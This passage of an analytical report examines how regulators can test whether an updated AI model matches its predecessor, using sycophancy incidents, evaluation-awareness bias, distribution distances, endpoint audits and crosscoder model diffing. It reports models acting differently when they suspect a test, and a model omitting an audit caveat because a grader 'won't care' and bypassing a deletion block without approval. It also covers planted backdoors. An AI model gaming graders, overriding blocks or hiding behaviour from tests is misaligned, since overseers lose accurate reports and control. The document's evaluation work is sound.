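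The only warning came from staff who felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not told its testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had good results everywhere else. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

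The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Evidence that each change is harmless therefore does not show that a version containing all of them is equivalent to the old one.

Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the release began on Thursday, 24 April. It finished the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear to OpenAI from users' reactions and its monitoring. The company changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

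OpenAI promised to let problems with deception, made-up facts or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. An open-ended search might also have helped. Using a model to compare the two versions' answers could have shown that the new one praised people more, though someone would still have had to decide that this was a reason to delay the launch.

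### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, can break this assumption. It biases a comparison if one version recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *u* when it takes a situation for real and at a rate *v* when it suspects a test, and that it recognises a share *r* of the tests. The tester measures

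$$M = (1 - r)\,u + r\,v.$$

Suppose two versions both misbehave 10% of the time when they think a situation is real and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 60%, their measured rates are 8.4% and 5.2%. The new version appears to misbehave over a third less, but the two misbehave equally often in real use. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model takes a scenario for a game and misbehaves more freely in it.

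The UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.7 and an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 to tell records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. Anthropic reported that the Opus 4.8 snapshot was right 79% of the time and Opus 4.7 68%. These figures measure how well each version can spot an imitation when asked. The evidence on how often each suspects a test unprompted is mixed. In one set of sabotage tests, Opus 4.8 remarked unprompted that it might be in a test 26.3% of the time, against 21.7% for Opus 4.7. In the tests that continued a sabotage attempt already under way, Opus 4.8 did so 1.2% of the time and Opus 4.7 3.4%.

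Differences of this size may not matter much. With the misbehavior rates in the example above, a model that recognized tests 4.6 percentage points more often would have a measured misbehavior rate less than 0.4 points lower. But a model can suspect a test without writing that it does, so the remarks give only a lower limit on how often it suspects one.

Developers mainly respond by making the tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the existing seeds. On Claude models, the two measures together cut evaluation awareness, as judged from what the models wrote, by a median of 47%. However, making the temptations less obvious meant placing them later, among mundane material, and some models overlooked them. Greater realism can therefore bias the results, because a model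 that never notices an opportunity to misbehave looks well behaved.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. They then showed a model an audit beside a record of real use and asked which was real. The share of cases in which it picked the audit rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The rate at which the audited models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, though it does not show that awareness of being tested had no effect.

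Making the simulated user's messages more realistic is not enough to make an audit realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* attributes the remaining gap to harmful scenarios and conversations that unfold unnaturally. Testers can improve the conversations, but a test of harmful behavior needs an opportunity for harm. Anthropic has since added a tool called Dish, which runs audits with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. Starting audits from real work also helps. Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but it had more trouble recognizing audits that continued employees' actual coding sessions.

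Anthropic also tries to suppress the model's awareness of being tested directly, by finding patterns in its internal activity that accompany recognising a test and dampening them while the model runs. In 200 scenarios with Opus 4.8, this reduced the model's remarks about testing and moderately increased misbehavior. Dampening meaningless patterns had the same effects, though mostly smaller, and the procedure also made the model's output worse overall. Some of the increase in misbehavior may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from removing its awareness.

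The effect also differed between versions. In earlier Claude models, the dampening mostly made them comply with requests they would normally refuse. In Opus 4.8, it also increased deception and important omissions. A tester therefore has to repeat the experiment on both versions, rather than subtract the bias estimated on the reference model from the new version's results.

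## What does the distance between output distributions tell a regulator?

The tests described so far compare two versions on qualities that testers chose to measure, such as accuracy or flattery. A distance between output distributions covers everything the two versions might write in response to a prompt, so it can detect a change that no tester anticipated. It also counts every change, whether harmful or trivial.

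### Three measures of distance

Suppose users ask a chatbot whether they can stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the chatbot has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask your doctor first" | 60% | 50% |
| "No" | 30% | 30% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any one answer or group of answers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) pairs this definition with an equivalent formula, half the sum of the absolute differences. With *P* for the old version's distribution and *Q* for the new one's,

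$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)| = \frac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the versions have no answer in common.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's two probabilities and averages it over the old version's answers:

$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.040.$$

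The distance between the two versions' output distributions measures how quickly the old version's answers show which version wrote them. At a distance of 0.040 per answer, it typically takes about 75 answers before the old version is 20 times as likely as the new one to have written them.

Swapping the two versions in the formula gives 0.047, and for rare harms the order matters much more. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the new one once in a hundred. The divergence is 0.010 when averaged over the old version's answers and 0.082 when averaged over the new version's. The first figure is lower because the old version almost never gives the harmful answer, so that answer gets almost no weight in the average. A regulator worried about new harms should ask for the average over the new version's answers.

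The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on how similar the answers are. The tester chooses a formula *k*, called a kernel, that scores the similarity of two texts. The MMD is large if two answers from the same version tend to be more alike than two answers from different versions:

$$MMD = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)].$$

*E* means the average, *y* and *y′* are separate answers from the old version, and *z* and *z′* are separate answers from the new one. Some statisticians call the square root of this quantity the MMD. If *k* is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the medicine example gives 0.46 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.02.

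### What a tester needs to compute them

If a question had only three possible answers, a tester could estimate the total variation distance by asking each version the question many times and counting how often it gave each answer. Counting fails for long answers because two are almost never identical, so even a model compared with itself would appear to be at a distance of nearly 1.

For long answers, a tester needs the probabilities that both versions assign to each token. Multiplying each version's token probabilities gives the probability of a whole answer, *P*(*y*) for the old version and *Q*(*y*) for the new one. The tester can then draw answers from the old version and average 1 − *Q*(*y*)/*P*(*y*), counting negative values as zero. With 10,000 answers, this average estimates the total variation distance to within about one percentage point. The same draws can be used to estimate the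 KL divergence, but a single answer with an extreme ratio can dominate that average. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes estimating it as far from straightforward.

The MMD needs only sampled text, so an outsider can estimate it too. Sampled text also reflects the whole model version, including any classifier that blocks requests, whereas token probabilities describe only the model behind the classifier.

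Testers often report a distance per token, which can look small even when the distance over a whole answer is large. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026), a paper on controlling what models write, uses a proof that these distances can add up. If two versions' output distributions differ by at most ε at each token, their distributions over answers of *n* tokens can differ by as much as *n*ε. At 0.001 per token, the distance for answers of 500 tokens could be 0.5.

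An average per token can also be small when the new version complies with a request the old one refused. Testers commonly feed both versions the old version's answer and compare their predictions one token at a time. Suppose the old version refuses a dangerous request in 50 tokens, while the new one starts with "Sure" and complies. Their predictions differ completely at the first token. But given the start of the old version's refusal, the new version may continue it just as the old one would. If it does, the average distance is only 1/50, or 0.02. A regulator should ask for the distance between whole answers.

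Per-token figures are more useful for compressed models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was about equal to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. A distance of 0.03 therefore means that the most likely token changed at roughly 3% of positions. No single factor converts KL divergence into this share, because the factor varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy whose most likely token changed more often had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases, but the lower total variation distance in only 1%.

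KL figures also look small because they shrink with the square of the change. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(*KL*/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0002 still allows a total variation distance of up to 0.01.

### Testing a model behind an interface

Many companies serve models that other companies developed, and their customers see only the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether such a service, or endpoint, really provides the model whose weights the developer published. Their test works as follows:

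1. Send the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect several answers to each.
2. Calculate the MMD between the two sets of answers. The kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token.
3. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time.
4. Conclude that the endpoint differs if the real MMD is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

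This is a two-sample test, which starts by assuming that both sets come from the same distribution and looks for evidence against that. The researchers tried it on models they had compressed or altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven differed from the published weights, even though the researchers accepted a match with either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version. One provider's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

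The distance was a poor guide to quality. On programming problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between two endpoints' scores. Two endpoints could both fail nearly every problem and still have very different output distributions, because one wrote faulty code and the other gibberish.

### Catching silent changes

The same method can compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. This matters to a regulator because an assessment is of little use if the provider later serves a different model under the same name. *Silent Updates* examined nine developers' services and found that none let an outsider verify that the model being served is the one in the published evaluation. Instead of relying on statistics, providers could supply a digital fingerprint of the exact files, as one hosting company, Replicate, already does.

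Research since 2025 has made monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and compares the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. On small open models, it detected changes as small as one more training step. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method works only where the provider returns token probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did.

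*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from output text alone. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, as "Queens" and "New York City" were in the Thinking Machines experiment. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can then change which token the model outputs. Eight of 53 endpoints changed during 23 days of monitoring. In one case, the provider confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

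In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a still newer test, which prompts a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors. Different models tend to pick different options. The audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents, and it detected most substitutions among 16 models. However, an endpoint can also fail the test because someone changed the system prompt or settings, and the result doesn't show which change occurred. A regulator would want to know about any of these changes, but a new system prompt may need a much smaller reassessment than a new model.

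A change can also affect one behavior without affecting another. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a commercial model began refusing two veterinary questions although its identifier had not changed. One of the study's measures of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. A monitor that tracked only the stable measure would not have detected the change.

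### A passed test does not prove closeness

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers, and cautions that passing it does not certify that a reseller serves the real model. As with test scores, failing to find a difference proves little, and with enough answers even a trivial difference will make a model fail.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) solves the statistical part of the problem with an equivalence test for the MMD, but someone still has to choose the margin. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen chance of success. Like the rule Lakens suggests, this has the drawback that a tester with fewer answers gets a wider margin.

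The MMD can also be small when the meaning of the answers changes a lot. Suppose the old version answers "Drink water" half the time and "Avoid bleach" half the time, while the new one answers "Drink bleach" half the time and "Avoid water" half the time. Each word is as common in each position as it was before, so the MMD with the kernel that Gao and colleagues used is zero, even though the total variation distance is 1, the maximum.

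Showing from text alone that the total variation distance is small takes a great many samples. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) calculate how many are needed for *N* possible outputs. A tester needs about *N*^(2/3) samples to tell two identical distributions from two clearly different ones, and up to about *N*/log *N* to tell two merely similar distributions from two clearly different ones. With a million possible outputs, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 samples in the first case and about 70,000 in the second. An answer of 50 tokens has around 10²⁵⁵ possible texts. Most are nonsense that no model would write, so the true requirement is lower, but it is still far more than anyone could collect. In practice, only someone with both versions' token probabilities can show that the total variation distance between long answers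 is small, and for a commercial model that usually means the developer.

### What a small distance guarantees

Total variation is worth this trouble because it limits how much harm can change. The harmful answers to a prompt are one of the groups of answers that the distance covers, so their combined probability cannot differ between versions by more than the distance. Averaging over *n* prompts gives

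$$|H_{new} - H_{old}| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} TV_i,$$

where *H* is a version's average probability of a harmful answer and *TV*ᵢ is the distance on prompt number *i*. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training, derives the same limit for any score between 0 and 1. In the medicine example, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.1, the most that the distance allowed.

Unlike any benchmark result, the guarantee holds for every definition of harm, including one the regulator adopts after the test. But it applies only to the prompts in the calculation, and a distance that looks small may not be negligible.

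In the earlier example, a service receives a billion prompts a day, and the new version complies with the one request in a million that seeks serious help with a weapon. If the versions are otherwise identical, the distance is 1 on those requests and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.000001, yet the new version gives a thousand harmful answers a day. To guarantee less than one extra harmful answer a day, a regulator would have to require an average distance below one in a billion. Rounding differences between servers could easily produce a larger average distance than that, and a random sample of prompts would probably include none of the affected requests.

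By contrast, a harmless change of style, such as the switch to British spelling, can push the distance close to 1 on every prompt with a long answer. The inequality then allows the rate of harm to change by almost 100 percentage points, so it is useless.

Sorting the answers into groups such as "refuses", "helps safely" and "helps harmfully" removes differences of style and leaves so few possible outcomes that a tester can estimate the distance by counting. But somebody has to judge which group each answer belongs to, and the guarantee covers only harms that the groups distinguish. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) also assigns a numerical loss to each response. If a wrong "Yes" about the medicine has a loss of 10 and the other answers have a loss of 0, the expected loss doubles from 1 to 2. That is much more informative for a regulator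 than a distance of 0.1, but it depends on the losses assigned.

### Which claims these tests suit

Distances work best for checking claims that nothing has changed. If a company serves a published model, its output distributions should match the original's exactly, apart from rounding, so any clear difference needs an explanation. For a compressed copy, a small total variation distance is better evidence of equivalence than a matching test score, because two models can get the same score while answering many questions differently. For a small patch, the distance on each prompt shows where the patch had an effect. A fix for one type of question should leave the answers to other questions almost unchanged.

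Even a small amount of training often changes a model's outputs on unrelated text. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on programming examples, and after one pass through 1,000 of them, their test could detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A retrained version will therefore nearly always fail the test. With only ten answers per prompt, the test distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of the time, and more answers would raise that figure.

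The distance also does not show what kind of change was made. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many pairs of open models on 10,000 texts. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.44 between a model and a copy compressed to 8 bits. A regulator who knew only these figures could not tell whether a model had been compressed or given new training.

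A failed test can still be a useful reason to look more closely. *Silent Updates* proposes that a provider update its documentation when outputs on a large set of prompts drift past a threshold. It would require a full re-evaluation only for larger changes, such as a shift in capability, a significant change in refusals or a new dangerous capability.

### Choosing and weighting the prompts

Few everyday prompts involve serious harm, so an average over all prompts gives dangerous requests almost no weight. A regulator can correct this by testing dangerous requests separately and giving them their own margin. In the example with a billion prompts a day, a thousand seek serious help with a weapon. If the distance on these, measured between groups of answers, is at most 0.01, the new version gives at most ten extra harmful answers a day. An average over all prompts would have to be at most 0.00000001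 to guarantee the same.

This works only if the test requests resemble the ones that real users and attackers send, and the right mix depends on the product. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on somebody else's model assemble their own prompts by risk category. Its examples include code that stores passwords and checks logins, which is important to a software company but would hardly feature in a test for weapons risks.

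Developers have an incentive to choose prompts on which the versions agree. If the prompts are fixed and public, developers can also train the new version to reproduce the old version's answers. *RADE* recommends running each update on a fresh set of prompts as well as a permanent one. *Silent Updates* suggests changing the prompts regularly or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, though it describes these measures only as ways to reduce the problem.

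Test prompts are harder to keep secret when testers have to send them to the provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize test queries and answer them with the genuine model. Testers can make their queries harder to recognize by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, unlike a single "x". They may also need permission to test, since six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

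## Can comparing the models' internals show what changed?

Behavioral tests and distances between output distributions both depend on the prompts, so they miss any change that none of the prompts brings out. Model diffing compares the computations inside the two versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) likens this to programmers reviewing only the changed lines of a program. If this worked as well for AI models, a regulator could see what an update had done without guessing beforehand which behaviors to test.

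### Weights, activations and features

The most obvious comparison is to subtract one version's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference. Unfortunately, that size says little about behavior. Reordering a network's neurons changes the stored weights a great deal and the outputs not at all. A small change can also matter a lot, depending on which inputs it affects. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, by a table of weights, and an update changes the table by Δ*W*. The layer's output then shifts by Δ*W* *x*. Let ε be the size of the update (the square root of the sum of all the squared changes). If the changes are random, the shift is about ε|*x*|/√*d* for any input. But if training has concentrated them on a single input pattern *v* of length 1, the shift is

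$$\varepsilon\,|v \cdot x|,$$

which is zero for inputs unrelated to the pattern and ε|*x*| for inputs that match it. In Llama 3.1 8B, *d* is 4,096, so on matching inputs the concentrated update has 64 times the effect of a random one of the same size. It could transform the answers to one kind of question and leave all the others alone.

Researchers therefore mostly compare activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads a text. Unlike the weights, which stay the same across prompts, activations differ for every token. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs 4,096 of them per token. A single activation rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents more concepts than a layer has activations and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers use the word "feature" for a direction, a fixed pattern across all 4,096 numbers that the model adds when something is present,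 such as a cake recipe or a request it is about to refuse. The methods that search for features depend on the hypothesis that models represent concepts this way.

To find features, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few at a time, it tends to learn directions that people can interpret.

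### One dictionary for two models

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic extended this idea to two models with the crosscoder, which works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at one layer.
2. Combine the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activations from that one list, using a separate set of directions for each model.
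4. Adjust the crosscoder until the errors for both models are small.

Every feature *i* ends up with two directions, *d*ᵢ(old) and *d*ᵢ(new), and their lengths show how much each model uses it. The new model's share is

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\,new}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\,old}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\,new}\rVert}.$$

A share near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A share near 1 means that the feature is specific to the new model, and a share near 0 means that it is specific to the old one.

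The first crosscoders made some existing features look new. They kept the list of strengths short by penalising the size of every entry, and this penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a feature has strength *s* in one model, and the crosscoder is trained to find the rebuilt strength *w* that minimises (*s* − *w*)² + 2*w*. The minimum is at *w* = *s* − 1, or at zero if *s* is below 1. A feature with strength 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one is therefore rebuilt with strengths 1 and 0. The new model's share of the feature's total strength rises from 0.67 to 1, so it looks as though the update created the feature.

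*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) credits Julian Minder and colleagues with identifying this shrinkage in 2025, along with a related fault in which one concept gets separate dictionary entries for the two models. The remedy is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, without changing their sizes.

Crosscoders are also prone to missing features that are new, which should worry a regulator more than false "new" features, which waste an auditor's time. A feature that both models use helps to reconstruct both sets of activations, so it reduces the crosscoder's error for two models instead of one. If the crosscoder can keep only 200 features per token, it therefore tends to keep common shared features over those that only the new model uses. Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed this bias on simulated data, where they knew which concepts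 were shared. All the crosscoders they tried learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones.

### Ten models with planted changes

The bias is worst when an update is narrow, because the changed features are then rare and weak. Kassem and colleagues built a crosscoder for this case. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared features and left the rest for features that might differ. They also added a second training goal, under which the non-shared features alone have to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

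$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{new} - x^{old}) - \sum_{i\ \text{non-shared}} (d_i^{\,new} - d_i^{\,old})\,z_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

The two versions generated part of the training text by each answering 100,000 prompts. Both versions then processed all the answers, so the text included passages where the two would have generated different things.

They tested the method on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately altered. For each, they took the three non-shared features with the highest share for the altered model and checked them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations while the model writes.

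| Altered models | What the training did | Effect of adding the main feature |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (2) | Taught a false claim about baking or about a vote on abortion in Kansas | The original model endorsed the claim |
| Secret word (1) | Taught the model to hint at the word "gold" without revealing it | Riddles, but not the word itself |
| Bad advice (6) | Trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice | Harmful answers, including on other topics |
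| Number lists (1) | Passed on a liking for cats through lists of numbers | More talk about animals in general |

The new crosscoder found a feature tied to the planted change in all ten models. Three older kinds each found one in four to six of them. In the model that liked cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects, though the texts that activated the feature most strongly contained both cats and number lists like those used in training.

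Steering worked on the original models as well as the altered ones. An original model that normally gave sound advice gave harmful advice when the right feature was added. The training had apparently made the model more likely to act on a harmful tendency it already had, rather than creating a new one. In the terms used for behavior, that is a change in propensity, and a comparison that looked only for new features could miss it. Steering shows that a feature can produce a behavior when strongly amplified, but it doesn't show how often the model uses that feature without steering.

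The method found the change in all ten models, which is a good result, but the test was small. A method that missed 26% of such changes would still have a 5% chance of finding ten in a row, and six of the ten models were variants of a single experiment. The crosscoder's training text also included the data used to alter each model, when that data was available. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, which matters because an outside auditor often wouldn't have it.

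To check for false alarms, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering with any of them had no effect on behavior. This is reassuring about noise, but regulators will compare models that differ. A harder check would use a harmless update, such as a switch to British spelling, to see whether an auditor could tell the resulting features from dangerous ones.

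### Averages, and whether planted changes are too easy to find

A much simpler method needs no dictionary. The tester runs the same *n* tokens of ordinary text through both versions and averages the difference in activations:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(x_t^{new} - x_t^{old}\big).$$

In a second 2025 paper, Minder and colleagues found that after narrow training this average often reveals the subject of the training, even when the text is unrelated. They translated the average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. An AI agent then used the results to question the model and work out what it had been trained on.

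Kassem and colleagues had an AI grader try to infer the purpose of the training from the crosscoder's output alone, then compared the results with the best that Minder's team had reported for each type of model. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and bad advice, and both got perfect scores on the secret word. Minder's averaging method did better on the model trained to favor cats, perhaps because its agent could keep asking questions.

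Averaging works when training shifts the activations slightly on every text, but works badly when the change appears only in rare situations. If an update shifts the activations by 10 units on one token in 100,000 and has no effect elsewhere, the average shift is 0.0001 units, which random variation would easily hide.

Minder and colleagues also raised an objection that applies to most of this research. They suspected that the traces were so easy to read because the models had overfitted to one narrow subject. When they mixed ordinary text into the training data, the traces largely disappeared. Kassem and colleagues tested the same four types of model, so their ten successes may be weak evidence that their method would work on a normal update, in which a developer trains on many kinds of data at once. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a mixed update of this kind. Jiralerspong and Bricken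 suggest that model diffing could hypothetically have caught its flattery, but they had difficulties when they tried their own crosscoder on pairs consisting of a base model and a further-trained version of it, which is close to the comparison OpenAI would have needed.

### Models with different designs

Jiralerspong and Bricken had more success comparing models that have less in common. A new release often has a new design, with different layer widths and a different way of dividing text into tokens, so nobody can subtract its activations from the old model's. A crosscoder can still compare the two models because it learns separate directions for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the crosscoder's dictionary of features into three parts, one shared and one for each model, and prevented each model's own features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. They compared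 Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B, training on 100 million matched pairs of activations.

In Qwen, the researchers found a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when they added the feature and a more truthful account when they subtracted it. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. When they steered with each feature on 30 prompts, the feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Earlier research had led them to expect political differences of this kind.

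The researchers had not expected to find a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. When they added the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they subtracted it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up. This is the study's best evidence that model diffing can reveal a difference nobody had thought to test for.

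The crosscoder's results still need a lot of checking. In the study, most of the features it assigned to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behavior. The researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out potentially worrying features, then tested those by steering. They recommend the method as a first screening step, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. This is the right tradeoff for a regulator if someone has time to check the alarms.

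Even an exclusive feature doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may encode the Chinese government's positions, but in a way that has no direct counterpart in Qwen. Similarly, an auditor who found a "virology" feature only in the new version could not conclude that the old version contained no knowledge of virology.

Chance also affected what the crosscoder found. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it three times from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature and some narrower features about Chinese policy appeared only twice. If each run has a two-in-three chance of finding a feature, a single run misses it a third of the time, while three independent runs all miss it about 4% of the time. Repeating the training is therefore worthwhile, though it cannot reveal features that the method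 is unable to detect.

### What developers examine before a release

Developers have begun to use evidence from models' internals in release assessments, mostly to examine a single model. One exception is the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Anthropic used model diffing to follow how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training, according to Jiralerspong and Bricken.

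For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One language model writes a description of a list of activations, and a second model tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate recovery, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or readable, although they became more informative as it went on.

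Anthropic gave this tool to an AI investigator, which read transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as worrying and looked for places where the activations did not fit the model's stated reasoning. In one task, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules overlapped, so adding both charges would count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool's description of the activations included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. In another transcript, Opus 5 got around a block on deleting database rows. The user had not approved this, but the tool's descriptions suggested that Opus 5 thought they had.

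No behavioral test would have revealed these apparent motives. But the analysis did not compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, and because it covered flagged transcripts, it can't be used to estimate how common such reasoning is. Most of the transcripts, and all the activations, came from an earlier training snapshot of Opus 5. Applying the findings to the released model assumes that it is equivalent to the snapshot in the relevant respects.

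Using the tool to compare two versions would also require accounting for differences between translators. Both parts of the tool start as copies of the model under study, so each version would normally get its own translator. If the descriptions of the new version mentioned graders more often, the cause could be the version or its translator, just as a change of judge can distort a comparison of audit scores. A tester could check by running each translator on both versions, if the versions are similar enough for that to work.

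Internal evidence may soon matter more, because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a new version writes down less of its reasoning than the reference model, its transcripts can show fewer problems even if its reasoning is no better.

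### When the comparison finds nothing

A feature that differs between two versions, and that changes behavior when a tester steers with it, is good evidence that something has changed. A search that finds no such feature is harder to interpret. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the update contains a harmful change. Let *m* be the method's miss rate and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is no harmful change. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a harmful change becomes

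$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose *p* is 10% and *f* is 20%. A clean result then lowers the probability to 0.7% if the miss rate is 5%, but only to 6.5% if the miss rate is 50%, which is in the range of the older crosscoders in Kassem's test. If the miss rate is 80%, a clean result leaves the probability at 10%.

Nobody knows the miss rate for updates to commercial models. The crosscoders in both studies examined one middle layer, and their dictionaries accounted for 72% to 82% of the variation in its activations. They could miss a change that showed up only in the unexplained variation or only in other layers, or a feature that appears only in response to a trigger missing from the text. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

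Testers could estimate the miss rate by planting changes. One team would make altered copies of the new version, each with a different harmful tendency, and another team would search for the changes without knowing what they were. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the second team would have to find all the changes in a test of 59 copies. The estimate would hold only for changes like the planted ones, so the first team would need to mix its harmful examples into a large and varied set of training data, as in a real update. Training only on the harmful examples could leave the traces that made narrow training easy to identify.

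If testers had a complete account of how each version works, they could compare the two accounts in full and would not need such estimates. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards such an account. Lindsey writes that because this has proved difficult, the team has moved over the past year to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. There has been more progress on tools that turn activations into text, and Anthropic bases some of its monitoring on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, describes how their team at Google DeepMind similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and their limits are poorly understood. For now,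 an internal comparison that finds no change can support a claim of equivalence based on other evidence, but it is not enough to establish equivalence by itself.

### What access a regulator would need

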